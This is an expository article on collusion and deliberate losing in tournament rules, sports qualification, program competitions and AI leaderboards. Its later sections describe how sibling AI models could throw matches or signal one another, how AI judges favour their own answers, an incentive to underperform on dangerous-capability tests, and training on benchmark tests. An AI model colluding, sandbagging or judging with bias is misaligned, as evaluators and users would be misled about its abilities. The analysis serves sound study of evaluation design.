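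Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, reached the same bound with a rule called Randomized King of the Hill. If one remaining contestant has beaten all the others, it wins. Otherwise, the rule removes a random contestant and everyone it beat, then repeats with the rest.

A pair u and v can gain at most a third. The argument uses the group made up of u, v and everyone who beat at least one of them. Drawing someone outside this group removes neither u nor v. When the rule first draws from the group, each remaining member is equally likely to be drawn. If only u and v remain in the group, one of them will win whatever the result of their match. If others remain and the rule draws one of them, at least one of u and v is eliminated immediately and their match no longer matters. If the rule draws u instead, the pair is better off if v won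 their match, and if it draws v, the pair is better off if u won. Either result therefore helps in only one of at least three equally likely cases.

King of the Hill is also fairer than a knockout in one respect. If Y beats both X and everyone X beats, X can still win a knockout through a lucky draw but can never win King of the Hill.

### Larger groups

Random knockout and King of the Hill both resist collusion by large groups poorly. Suppose eight contestants include a favourite that beats everyone except one rival, and the rival loses to everyone else. In a random knockout, the favourite fails to win only if it meets the rival in the first round, so the other seven contestants have a joint chance of 1 in 7, or about 14%. If those seven collude and six of them deliberately lose to the rival, the rival beats everyone and the group's chance rises to 100%. Under King of the Hill, it rises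 from 25% to 100%. With more contestants in the same pattern, the gain approaches 100 percentage points under both rules.

No Condorcet-consistent rule can fully prevent such gains. Schneider and colleagues extended the three-way cycle to a circle of 2k − 1 contestants, each of which beats the next k − 1. Any contestant and the k − 1 that beat it form a group of k that can make it unbeaten. On average, these groups hold k/(2k − 1) of the winning probability, so at least one of them can gain

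(k − 1)/(2k − 1)

or more. This is one third for pairs, two fifths for groups of three, and close to one half for large groups.

Schvartzman and colleagues disproved a conjecture by Schneider and colleagues that some rule would match this limit for every group size. They showed that with 1,878 contestants, no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit every group of up to 939 colluders to a gain of one half. There are far too many possible rules to check one by one, so they proved that if any rule kept every group's gain to one half, one particular rule would. They then found a six-contestant example in which three colluders gain five ninths under that rule.

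The rule is the maximal lottery, applied to wins and losses instead of vote counts. Under it, any contestant and those that beat it always hold at least half the winning probability between them, so a group that makes one of its members unbeaten raises its combined chance of winning by at most one half. Groups may gain more in other ways. To limit those gains, Schvartzman and colleagues combined the maximal lottery with a random pick. If nobody is unbeaten, the organiser uses the maximal lottery with probability two thirds and picks a contestant at random with probability one third. No group of any size can then gain more than two thirds.

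However, the mixture isn't monotone, so a single contestant can sometimes gain by losing on purpose, even though the rule limits collusion by hundreds of contestants. In one example, a contestant raises its chance of winning under the maximal lottery from 20% to 33% by losing a match it could have won.

Researchers have found rules that better resist collusion by groups of three. Randomized Death Match repeatedly draws two remaining contestants at random and eliminates the one that lost their match. Under this rule, a pair can raise its combined chance of winning by at most one third through collusion. *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* (2023) shows that the exact limit for groups of three is 31/60, or about 52%. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) lowers the limit for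 groups of three to one half with a rule called SignificantOnly. When the results are close to producing an unbeaten contestant, this rule gives most of the winning probability to a few contestants, because colluders can gain the most in those cases.

| Rule | Largest gain for pairs | For groups of three | As groups grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most wins | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Random knockout | 1/3 | At least 2/3 | Approaches 1 |
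| Randomized King of the Hill | 1/3 | At least 1/2 | Approaches 1 |
| Randomized Death Match | 1/3 | 31/60 | Approaches 1 |
| SignificantOnly | 1/3 | 1/2 | – |
| Maximal lottery mixture | At most 2/3 | At most 2/3 | At most 2/3 |
| Lowest possible for any Condorcet-consistent rule | 1/3 | At least 2/5 | Unknown, but above 1/2 and at most 2/3 |

Mikšaník and colleagues also changed the knockout so that small groups of d contestants meet at each stage instead of pairs. A contestant that beats everyone else in its group advances. If no contestant does, the organiser draws one from the group at random. With groups of three, three colluders can gain at most 85 percentage points, however many contestants enter. This protection is weak, but the rule is monotone, and a larger d gives a similar guarantee for any fixed number of colluders.

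Schvartzman and colleagues concede that a 939-team coalition is hard to imagine in a real tournament. Such a coalition is more plausible among computer programs, since one company could enter hundreds of copies.

### Partners who would rather win themselves

The measure used so far treats partners as indifferent to which of them wins. Most contestants would rather win themselves, which makes collusion less attractive. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue, 2024) describes this preference with a selfishness parameter λ. A contestant will reduce their own chance of winning by s only if the pair's joint chance rises by more than λs, so the partner's chance must rise by more than (λ + 1)s. Contestants care equally about both partners' chances when λ = 0, and twice as much about their own when λ = 1.

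The three-way cycle shows that selfishness below λ = 1 is not enough to prevent collusion under a Condorcet-consistent rule. If A throws its match to B, A loses its whole chance r_A and B gains 1 − r_B. To make this unattractive, the rule must satisfy

1 − r_B ≤ (λ + 1) r_A.

The same must hold when B throws to C and when C throws to A. Adding the three conditions gives 2 ≤ λ + 1, so λ must be at least 1. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue conjectured that some monotone rule works at exactly λ = 1, and they found such rules for up to six contestants by computer search.

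The familiar rules fall far short of this. In one example, a field of 100 has a favourite that loses only to one rival, and that rival loses to everyone else. Under Randomized Death Match, the rival has about a 0.02% chance of winning. If it throws its match against the favourite, it gives up that chance but raises the favourite's by 2 percentage points, about 99 times what it gave up. In a knockout, the rival has no chance of winning, so it can help the favourite without giving anything up, and no level of selfishness would deter it.

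A rule can fix this by rewarding contestants for whom they beat as well as how often they win. The rival then has a real chance of winning the tournament, which it loses if it throws the match. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, used this idea in the first rule that works at a fixed λ for any number of contestants. Their rule requires λ = 11, which means contestants must value their own win twelve times as much as a partner's. Ding, Li and Wang (2026), in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, reduced this to λ = 2 by adding a bonus for beating a contestant that has no other losses. It is not known whether any rule achieves λ = 1 for every number of contestants.

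The improvement has a drawback if partners are less selfish than the organiser assumed. For pairs that care only about their joint chance, the guarantee at λ = 2 allows a gain of up to two thirds, twice the limit for a random knockout. Ding and colleagues also proved that no pair can multiply its joint chance by more than 1.5 under Randomized Death Match, which is the best possible factor. This protects better against manipulation by weak contestants than a limit of one third, because a pair with a 2% chance could raise it only to 3%.

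### How qualification rules and drafts reward a loss

Many sports use a group stage followed by a knockout, which can make a worse result more valuable than a better one. In the women's badminton doubles at the 2012 Olympics, the top two teams in each group of four advanced to the knockout. An upset in one group left one of the world's best teams with a low seed. Some teams that had already qualified from other groups then preferred to finish lower, to postpone meeting that team. Four teams tried to lose their last group matches, and the organisers disqualified all of them.

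The 1982 World Cup match between West Germany and Austria was closer to collusion. Two of the four teams in their group would advance. Algeria had already finished with two wins and a loss, Austria had won both its matches, and West Germany had won one and lost one. West Germany needed to win, and Austria would advance unless it lost heavily, so a narrow West German win would take both through at Algeria's expense. West Germany scored early, both teams more or less stopped competing, and the match ended 1–0.

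Many spectators believed that the teams had agreed on this beforehand, but nobody formally investigated. The teams may not have needed an agreement, because once West Germany led by one goal, neither had much reason to attack. Even purely selfish teams could have played this way, since neither had to sacrifice anything.

Marc Pauly studied such formats in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?* (2014). As Schneider and colleagues summarise the result, the problem arises in the group stage, and no change to the second stage can make the whole tournament strategyproof. According to *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments* (2022), a 2017 theorem by Vong shows that the incentive to throw matches disappears exactly when only the winner of each group advances. If two teams advance, a team may prefer to come second, or to influence which other team goes through.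 Advancing only the winner prevents this, but the organiser then has to run more groups or a smaller second stage, and a team that loses early may have nothing left to play for.

Csató (2017), in *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over*, examined a format common in handball, where teams carry their results against fellow qualifiers into the next group stage. He showed that a team can benefit from throwing a match because doing so can change which teams qualify.

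For example, suppose three of four teams advance, with two points for a win and one for a draw. X has beaten Y and lost to Z, and still has to play W. Y has beaten Z and W, and W has beaten Z, so Y has four points and the others have two each.

| X's result against W | Teams that advance | Points X carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| Win | X, Y and Z (Z ahead of W on goal difference) | 2, from beating Y |
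| Draw | X, Y and W | 3, from beating Y and drawing with W |

X advances either way, but it starts the next stage with an extra point if it deliberately fails to beat W. Csató proposed two alternatives that remove the incentive and compared them with the original format in simulations.

Rules can also reward losing when teams can qualify through several competitions. Dagaev and Sonin showed in 2018 how to avoid this when places come from one league and several knockout cups. They also found that, before the 2015/16 season, the Europa League's qualification rules could reward losing. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2018) notes that later work found the same flaw in Champions League qualification for the three seasons between 2016 and 2019. These findings don't show that any club lost on purpose.

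Drafts reward losing more directly. In a traditional draft, the teams with the worst records choose first among the new players, which is meant to keep a league competitive. A team with no chance of reaching the play-offs can gain from further losses. *Losing to Win* (2002), by Beck Taylor and Justin Trogdon, compared three NBA basketball seasons with different draft rules, as the league introduced a lottery for the draft order and later changed it. Teams were more likely to lose when the rules rewarded losing.

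This is good evidence that incentives matter, but weaker evidence of deliberate losing, since a team out of contention may simply be resting its best players or trying out young ones. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* cites a 2019 study by Fornwagner as probably the first evidence that teams follow a concrete strategy for losing.

A draft lottery with equal odds for every team outside the play-offs removes the reward for finishing last instead of second to last. It may create a new reason to lose near the cutoff, where a weak team might prefer a chance at the first pick to a short stay in the play-offs.

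### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to give contestants less information. Since 1986, the World Cup has held the last two matches in each group at the same time, so that opponents don't know in advance which score will suit them both. They can still follow the other match as it happens, so this reduces the opportunity to collude but doesn't remove it.

Schneider and colleagues suggest publishing a knockout bracket as late as possible, because the limit of one third applies only while the draw is unknown. Once a pair sees that it has a bad bracket, fixing a match can raise its chance of winning from zero to certainty. Late publication inconveniences athletes and spectators and may reduce ticket sales, but it would be practical at a one-day event at a single venue.

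They also argue that organisers may need penalties about as large as the value of winning. If a title is worth v, a pair can gain up to v/3 by fixing a match under the best rules. If officials catch one fix in ten, the penalty must be at least 3.3v to offset that gain.

Other remedies change the format. *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments* describes proposals to let the best group-stage teams choose their knockout opponents. This would have addressed the badminton problem, because a group winner could have avoided the strong team with the low seed.

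The clearest measured effect comes from a simulation of the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup. Two play-off places were reserved for teams that had done well in an earlier competition, the Nations League. A team in line for one of these places could improve its chances by losing to a team ahead of it in the line, if the loss helped that team qualify another way. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) found that Hungary, Slovenia and Montenegro could each raise their chance of qualifying by more than 0.5% by losing on purpose. A small change, placing certain pairs of teams in different groups, essentially removed the incentive, since a team can't throw a match to a rival it doesn't play.

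### When the results carry over

The theorems on collusion assume that only first place has value, but many competitions also pay for lower places. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) extends King of the Hill to produce a full ranking. The extended rule draws a contestant at random, ranks everyone who beat it above it and everyone who lost to it below it, then repeats this within each group. If all prizes lie between 0 and 1 and never increase down the ranking, no pair can gain more than one third in expected prize money by colluding.

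If the prizes fall by equal steps from first place to last, no group of any size can gain by fixing matches among its members. A contestant's expected prize then depends only on its number of wins, and a fixed match just moves a win from one member to another. An organiser that can choose the prizes can therefore do more against collusion than one that can choose only the tournament rule. But equal steps may be hard to arrange when much of the reward comes from publicity for the winner.

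The results also assume that contestants can throw matches to one another, as programs can when they play each other directly. In a preference arena, visitors decide each battle, and a model normally can't tell which rival it is facing. It could give bad answers in every battle, but it would have trouble losing only to a chosen partner.

Finally, the model gives each pair one fixed result, which the colluders know in advance. The limit of one third still holds if results are uncertain, but the true gain may be much smaller. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, studied tournaments in which results are independent and nobody wins any match with a probability above 1/2 + ε. Under a random knockout or Randomized Death Match, a pair can then gain at most

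ε/3 + 2ε²/3,

and no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee less. If the percentages in the three-model example were the chances of winning single matches, the highest would be 70%, so ε would be 0.2 and the limit about 9 percentage points. The largest gain actually available in a random knockout would be about 3 points, from C always losing to A.

Programs can play far more games than people can, which reduces luck but makes collusion more valuable. A program that wins 60% of single games against an opponent wins a 101-game match about 98% of the time. If no contestant wins more than 60% of single games against any other, moving from single games to 101-game matches raises the limit on what a pair can gain by colluding from 4 percentage points to about 31.

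## Losing on purpose and collusion in contests between AI systems

Match-fixing is easier among programs than among people, because one team can write both contestants and loses little by having one of its many entries lose on purpose. The clearest documented case comes from a 2004 competition whose rules allowed match-fixing.

### The 2004 prisoner's dilemma competition

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the iterated version, the same players repeat the choice many times and can react to earlier moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two well-known tournaments for programs playing the iterated game. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both.

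Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham and two colleagues organised an anniversary competition in 2004. Each of the 223 programs played all the others, and the highest points total won. One league added noise, a small chance that a move came out wrong. Axelrod had limited researchers to one program each, but the new organisers invited them to enter several.

A group at the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28, or 112 programs, according to Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. (Press coverage at the time put the number at 60.) The paper describes how such a team works:

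- Every program opens with a fixed sequence of moves, which tells the others on its team what it is.
- When an ordinary member recognises its leader, it cooperates for the rest of the game while the leader defects.
- When two ordinary members meet, both cooperate.
- Against outsiders, ordinary members always defect and the leader plays tit-for-tat.

In the league without noise, Southampton programs took the first three places, the best with 117,057 points. The highest-scoring program from outside the team had 100,611, about 14% less than the winner. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported that many of the sacrificed programs finished at the bottom. The university's announcement, Lewis's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (2004), openly described the programs as colluding, and Kendall said the rules did not forbid collusion.

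Scoring by total points made the scheme very effective. In a game of 200 rounds, two cooperating players get 600 points each, but a helper gives its leader close to 1,000 and holds an outsider to about 200. Compared with honest cooperation, each helper widens the leader's advantage by up to 800 points, and 27 helpers widen it by up to 21,600. The leader doesn't have to play especially well. In simulations by Rogers and colleagues with 10% noise, tit-for-tat came sixth among 18 ordinary strategies, but a leader using it with two helpers won 86% of tournaments against the same field.

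The Southampton group protected its opening signal against noise with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a receiver can repair a damaged message. Its 2005 entry used a 15-move code that tolerates up to three wrong moves, which is enough about 94% of the time at 10% noise. Noise also hurts honest programs, because one accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations. Team members can avoid this by ignoring mistakes by any program they have recognised.

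### Why limiting entries was not enough

A rival team, Slany and Kienreich, had planned a larger entry. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they say they submitted an "emperor" and more than 10,000 clones, of which the organisers admitted one. They calculate that 100 more helpers would have let them win easily. Each helper would have given their leader about 1,000 points and every other entry about 200, for a final score of 196,291 against Southampton's 137,057.

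For 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, which was unlikely to stop collusion if two helpers could be enough. More researchers then entered teams, and members of different teams took three of the top four places in the league without noise. Southampton won the noisy league again, by 5%.

The organisers also held a league with one entry per team, which is a much stronger rule if they know who belongs to which team. Slany and Kienreich had already tested whether they did by submitting programs from a Romanian email account in the name of an invented student, Constantin Ionescu. The organisers apparently never noticed, and one of these programs came fifth in a 2005 league.

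Checking match records for collusion is no more reliable. In the one-entry league, Slany and Kienreich's own program came a close second, and they noticed that two of the weakest entries seemed to be feeding points to the winner. But the same two had also fed points to their program, which they knew had not colluded, so they concluded that the pattern was most likely accidental. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every set of programs, whether the programs are colluding. That limit matters less in practice than the risk of false suspicion, because an organiser only has to judge the games actually played, and even those can look suspicious by chance.

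The organiser could reduce the gain without banning teams by averaging each program's results against all the members of a team and counting the average as one opponent. Twenty-seven helpers would then add no more than one helper would, which is at most 800 points in the example. The organiser would still need to know who submitted each program.

Counting games won instead of points would be a poor alternative here. A program that always defects can never score less than its opponent in a game, so the rule would reward a strategy that Axelrod's tournaments had shown to be weak.

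### How poker competitions choose a winner

In poker, a program can help a partner by deliberately losing chips to it. How much this helps depends on the rule for choosing a winner, and the Annual Computer Poker Competition used two such rules side by side. At the first event, described by Littman and Zinkevich in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, one tournament rewarded total winnings and the other rewarded the number of opponents beaten.

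The results of the first tournament show how much one weak opponent can affect a ranking. The program Monash BPP lost to two of its three rivals but won 1.17 small bets (the basic betting unit) per hand from the third, Teddy. Nothing suggests that Teddy lost on purpose, but this one result nearly cancelled Monash BPP's losses and put it third of four. If Teddy had lost more than about 2.43 small bets per hand to it, Monash BPP would have finished first by total winnings, though it would still have beaten only one opponent.

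By 2008, the second rule had become an instant runoff, according to *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008). The organiser repeatedly removes the worst performer and recalculates the standings without its games. This makes chip dumping less effective, because a program that gives away enough chips tends to be eliminated early, and the chips it gave away then no longer count.

The choice of rule has also changed the order of honest programs. In the 2012 no-limit event, one program never lost a match and won the runoff, but came second by total winnings. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* attributes the total-winnings victory to the chips that winner took from weaker entries. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* lists PokerBot5 as second by total winnings and fifth in the runoff. Neither rule is simply correct, because exploiting weak opponents is part of poker,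 but a leaderboard that rewards it also rewards a producer for supplying weak opponents.

Elimination works less well when the helpers are good players. Rogers and colleagues tried it on simulated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with 10% noise and a team of five:

| Format | Tournaments won by the team |
|---|---|
| Ordinary round robin | 96% |
| Successful programs multiply in the next round | 94% |
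| Remove the lowest score over all rounds so far | 100% |
| Remove the lowest score in the latest round | 55% |

The helpers gained more by cooperating with one another than they lost to their leader, so they ranked just behind it and survived. Removing the weakest programs only increased the team's share of the field. The lower figure in the last row seems to be due more to luck, since one noisy round decides which programs leave. Without noise, honest programs cooperate more successfully and the helpers fall behind. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) likewise notes that in evolutionary contests the helpers die out and leave the leader with nobody to exploit.

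### Game Arena's rules

Kaggle Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025, ranks general-purpose AI models by having them play games. Its first event was a chess knockout with eight models, seeded from preliminary matches, as *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reported. A model needed 2.5 points from at most four games to advance. The knockout was only an exhibition, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said the permanent ranking would come from a round robin with more than a hundred matches per pair. The first published list used at least 40 matches per pair, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*.

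Separating the knockout from the permanent ranking is sensible, because losing a knockout match on purpose can't change the ranking. But the ranking sometimes determines who enters the knockout. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a February 2026 poker event in which the top eight models on the poker leaderboard qualified for a knockout. In such an event, a producer with two models near the cutoff would have some reason to let one help the other qualify.

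The organiser selected the models for the chess exhibition, so nobody could flood the field with entries. It did not keep siblings (models from the same producer) apart, since Google and OpenAI each had two of the eight places. Google is both organiser and contestant, and in February 2026 its models held the top two places in chess and in Werewolf, a conversational bluffing game. The game software is open source, so outsiders can at least check how the matches work.

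Kaggle contests for purpose-built programs are more vulnerable to the 2004 tactic. The Pokémon Company's *AIはポケカを超えられるか?* set a limit of five submissions per team per day in a 2026 contest for programs that play the Pokémon card game. The contest ran for about two months, so a team could make roughly 300 submissions. To limit collusion, an organiser has to restrict how many of a team's programs can play at the same time and whether they can play each other.

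### When losing now raises a later rating

Some rating systems can reward a player for losing on purpose, even without a partner. Glicko-2, a successor to Elo, tracks how erratic each player's results are, as does the system used by the programming-contest site TopCoder. Both systems change a player's rating faster when this measure, called volatility, is high, because erratic results suggest that the current rating may be wrong. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) explains that a player can lose on purpose to raise their volatility, then play honestly and make larger gains. Players discovered this in TopCoder contests and in the mobile game Pokémon Go.

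A simplified example shows how losing on purpose can lead to a higher rating. Suppose a steady player rated 1,500 can now perform at 2,000. Each contest closes 10% of the gap between rating and performance for a steady player, but 50% for a volatile one. Three honest contests bring the rating to about 1,636. If the player instead performs at 1,000 in the first contest, the rating drops to 1,450. If that makes the player volatile, two honest contests then bring the rating to about 1,863.

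Ebtekar and Liu designed a system, Elo-MMR, in which this cannot happen. They prove that improving a player's place in any past contest never lowers that player's current rating. The proof follows the improvement forward in three steps:

1. A better place turns some losses into ties or wins, which raises the system's estimate of how well the player performed.
2. The rating rises with every past performance estimate, because the weight of a contest does not depend on how well the player did in it.
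3. The higher rating carries over into later contests and raises those estimates too.

Elo-MMR closes the loophole but keeps the useful part of volatility, which is that erratic players' ratings move faster. The theorem assumes that the player's choice of contests stays fixed, along with everyone else's ratings and relative places. It therefore does not cover players who skip contests to protect a rating, or partners who lose to each other on purpose.

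A refitted Bradley-Terry score does not have the volatility fault, because changing a loss to a win never reduces a model's lead over any other model. Suppose one vote changes from a loss for model j against k to a win, and all other votes and their weights stay the same. The fit moves j up relative to k. Any third model shifts only because its opponents have shifted, and to a first approximation its shift is a weighted average of theirs. An average can't lie outside the values it averages, so no other model can rise more than j. Making the change in many tiny steps extends the argument to the whole vote.

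Ordinary Elo at its usual settings also gives players no reason to lose on purpose. With K at 32, being rated one point lower improves a player's next rating change by less than 0.05 points, so losing first never leaves the player better off.

The incentive to lose on purpose can also come from outside the rating formula. If high scores on a test trigger restrictions, as they might on a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer has a reason to want a low score.

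### What a sibling's losses are worth

Even when a model can't gain by losing, its producer can gain if the loss helps another of the producer's models. In the three-model example, suppose A and C have the same producer. A has 112 wins to B's 118. If C throws seven of the 40 battles it would have won against A, A has 119 wins and takes first place. If C throws all 40, A goes from about 14 points behind B to about 96 ahead.

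C would not need to recognise A. If it gave useless answers in every battle, A would gain 40 wins and B would gain 30, putting A ahead by 152 to 148. This amounts to removing C from the comparison, and it works here because A beats B head to head. It would not help a producer whose stronger model loses to its main rival.

The gain shrinks quickly in a larger field. If K models all meet equally often, and the stronger sibling would honestly win a share p of battles against the weaker one, throwing all of those battles raises its score by roughly

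695 × (1 − p) / (K − 1) points.

This assumes an average win rate near 50% and holds the other scores fixed. With an honest win rate of 64%, one sibling adds about 36 points among 8 models, 5 among 50 and 0.6 among 427. One sibling is therefore a serious concern in a small game tournament, but on Arena's main text list the gain would hardly justify the effort. Twenty siblings on that list would add about 12 points, which is more than the gap between its top two models.

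Leaving matches between siblings out of the fit would remove the direct gain from throwing them, but not the gain from giving bad answers to everyone. A Condorcet rule would also help if B and C were siblings, because no result between them can displace A. But when the majorities form a cycle, throwing a match can still help the colluders, as the one-third bound on collusion shows.

Throwing only selected matches is difficult on Arena but easier in a game tournament, where a program can use its opening moves as a signal, as the Southampton programs did. In Werewolf, players could identify themselves with agreed phrases. There seems to be no public evidence that a producer has done this with a general-purpose model. Training one to do it would be risky because the moves are on record and an employee could reveal the plan.

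### AI judges that are also candidates

Many evaluations use AI models to judge other models' answers. When a judge is also on the leaderboard, it is both a voter and a candidate, so its verdicts may affect its own rank.

A model that is barred from judging its own answers can still improve its rank by misjudging its rivals. In the three-model example, if A judged the battles between B and C, seven false verdicts for C would put A first. A rule is impartial if no participant's vote can affect whether that participant wins. The mathematician Ron Holzman and the economist Hervé Moulin studied such rules in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (2013), for groups in which each member nominates one other member.

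With three candidates, no impartial rule can always choose a candidate whom both others nominate. Suppose X nominates Y, Y nominates Z, Z nominates X, and the rule picks X. If X nominates Z instead, both of Z's rivals have nominated Z, so Z should win. But then X has lost by changing its own vote, so the rule is not impartial. The same argument works if the rule first picks Y or Z. For larger groups, Holzman and Moulin proved that no impartial rule can both always choose a candidate whom everyone else nominates and never choose one whom nobody nominates.

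Randomness partly solves this problem. In *Sum of Us* (2011), Noga Alon and colleagues studied elections in which participants can approve of as many others as they like. They showed that an impartial rule without randomness can't guarantee a winner with any fixed share of the most popular participant's votes. Their alternative randomly divides participants into voters and candidates, then elects the candidate with the most votes from the voters. The most popular participant has a one-half chance of being a candidate, and about half of its supporters will then be voters, so the winner has on average at least a quarter of the highest vote count.

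With AI judges, the organiser would have to put all of a producer's models in the same group, since a judge can favour its producer's other models as well as itself. The method also suits a single prize better than a leaderboard, because if each group judged the other, the organiser would have two lists and no impartial votes for combining them. Unranked judges avoid this problem, provided they have no ties to the ranked models.

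The problem measured so far is bias, which can distort a ranking even when no model is acting strategically. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared the scores of nine AI judges with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers, using the human ratings to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically gave their own answers higher scores than this comparison justified, and also favoured other models from their own families.

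Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's answers often are better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answer was right. Much of the capable models' preference for their own answers was correct. But stronger models were more inclined than weaker ones to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful bias. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the size of the effect may have changed, but an organiser can repeat either test on its current judges.

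## Training on the test and the choice of averaging rule

A benchmark with known answers has no voters and no matches between models, so most of the tactics described so far don't work on it. But a producer can train its model on the test, and a model that has memorised the answers gets a score that overstates how well it would do on new questions. How far this raises the model's rank depends partly on how the organiser combines scores from different tasks.

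### Training on a task as bribery

We can apply voting theory to a benchmark by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Each task's ballot ranks the models by their scores on that task, and the averaging rule combines the ballots. Strategyproofness is the wrong standard here because tasks have no preferences to misreport. A producer who trains a model on the test resembles an outsider who bribes voters.

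In shift bribery, a problem from computational voting theory, a briber with a limited budget wants one candidate to win. Each bribe moves that candidate up one voter's ballot without changing the order of the others. Training on a task likewise raises one model's score without changing its rivals' scores. Gordienko and colleagues show that the two problems match exactly for rules that use only the order of the models on each task, provided that doing better on a task never lowers a model's final place. They assume that training on a task costs the same however far the model then climbs, which corresponds to all-or-nothing prices for bribes.

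Finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under both the Borda count and mean win rate. Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model matches or beats, averaged over tasks, and it gives the same order as the Borda count when no scores are tied. As with dishonest ballots, this hardness gives little protection in practice. A benchmark with 24 tasks has about 17 million possible sets, few enough for a computer to check them all. For larger benchmarks where every task costs the same, a fast algorithm finds a set with at most 1.5 times the smallest possible number of tasks, plus one. A producer with enough money can also train on every task.

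### Counting the tasks a producer needs

Gordienko and colleagues therefore also measure how hard it is to rig a particular benchmark. A benchmark's instance-level robustness for a given model is the smallest number of tasks the model's producer must train on for the model to take first place or tie for it. In their experiments, training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else.

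In this invented example, the producer of X wants first place.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Median | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 79 | 80 | 100% |
| Q | 85 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 72 | 70 | 67% |
| R | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 50 | 62 | 65 | 13% |
| X | 80 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 30 | 59 | 65 | 20% |

The answer depends on the rule:

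- **Mean: two tasks.** X trails P by 100 points in total. Task 5 offers a gain of 70 points and task 4 a gain of 50, which together are enough.
- **Median: two tasks.** To match P's median of 80, X needs at least 80 on three tasks. It already has that on task 1.
- **Pairwise majority: three tasks.** This rule puts one model above another if it does at least as well on at least half of the tasks. X trails both P and Q on all five, so it needs three. It already beats R on three.
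- **Mean win rate: four tasks.** P matches or beats a rival 15 times and X only 3 times, a gap of 12. Training on task 4 or 5 gives X three more wins and takes one from P, which closes the gap by 4. Each of the other tasks closes it by 3. Three tasks close it by at most 11, so X needs a fourth.

For the mean, the general method is to sort the tasks by how much the model could gain on each, from G₁ down, and find the smallest k for which

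G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ number of tasks × (leader's mean − model's mean).

Mean win rate and pairwise majority are harder to compute because the model has to overtake every rival using the same set of tasks, and a set that works against one rival may fail against another. Gordienko and colleagues still solved these cases exactly with standard optimisation software.

### Results on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard

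The analysis used real scores from two sources. HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, provided scores for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard provided scores for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The analysis was repeated with each model as the one to promote. The table gives the number of tasks the median model needed to reach the top and the share of models that needed five or fewer.

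| Rule | MMLU: tasks needed | MMLU: five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed | BIG-Bench Hard: five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 14% | 13 (54%) | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9% | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 5% | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 5% | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

For a typical model, mean win rate is clearly the hardest rule to manipulate. Manipulating pairwise majority never takes more than half of the tasks, rounded up, because a model that comes first on half of them at least ties with every rival. Its medians of 29 and 12 equal these maximums.

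A rough calculation suggests why mean win rate does so well. If a model does equally well on every task and training brings it to 100%, the share of tasks it needs is about

(leader's average − model's average) / (100% − model's average).

Suppose the leader solves 75% of questions and the model solves 45% without training on the test. Under the mean, the model needs perfect scores on 30/55, or about 55%, of the tasks to tie the leader. In a large field, however, the leader may match or beat 95% of its rivals, while a typical model matches or beats half. Under mean win rate, the model would need perfect scores on 45/50, or 90%, of the tasks. Mean win rate requires more tasks because the leader's win rate is already close to perfect, while its score on a hard test is not.

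The advantage therefore depends on assuming that training produces perfect scores. If training lifted a model only just past the best rival on each task, the model would need to train on more tasks under the mean and the same number under mean win rate. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that leaked data may help only partly and may harm performance elsewhere.

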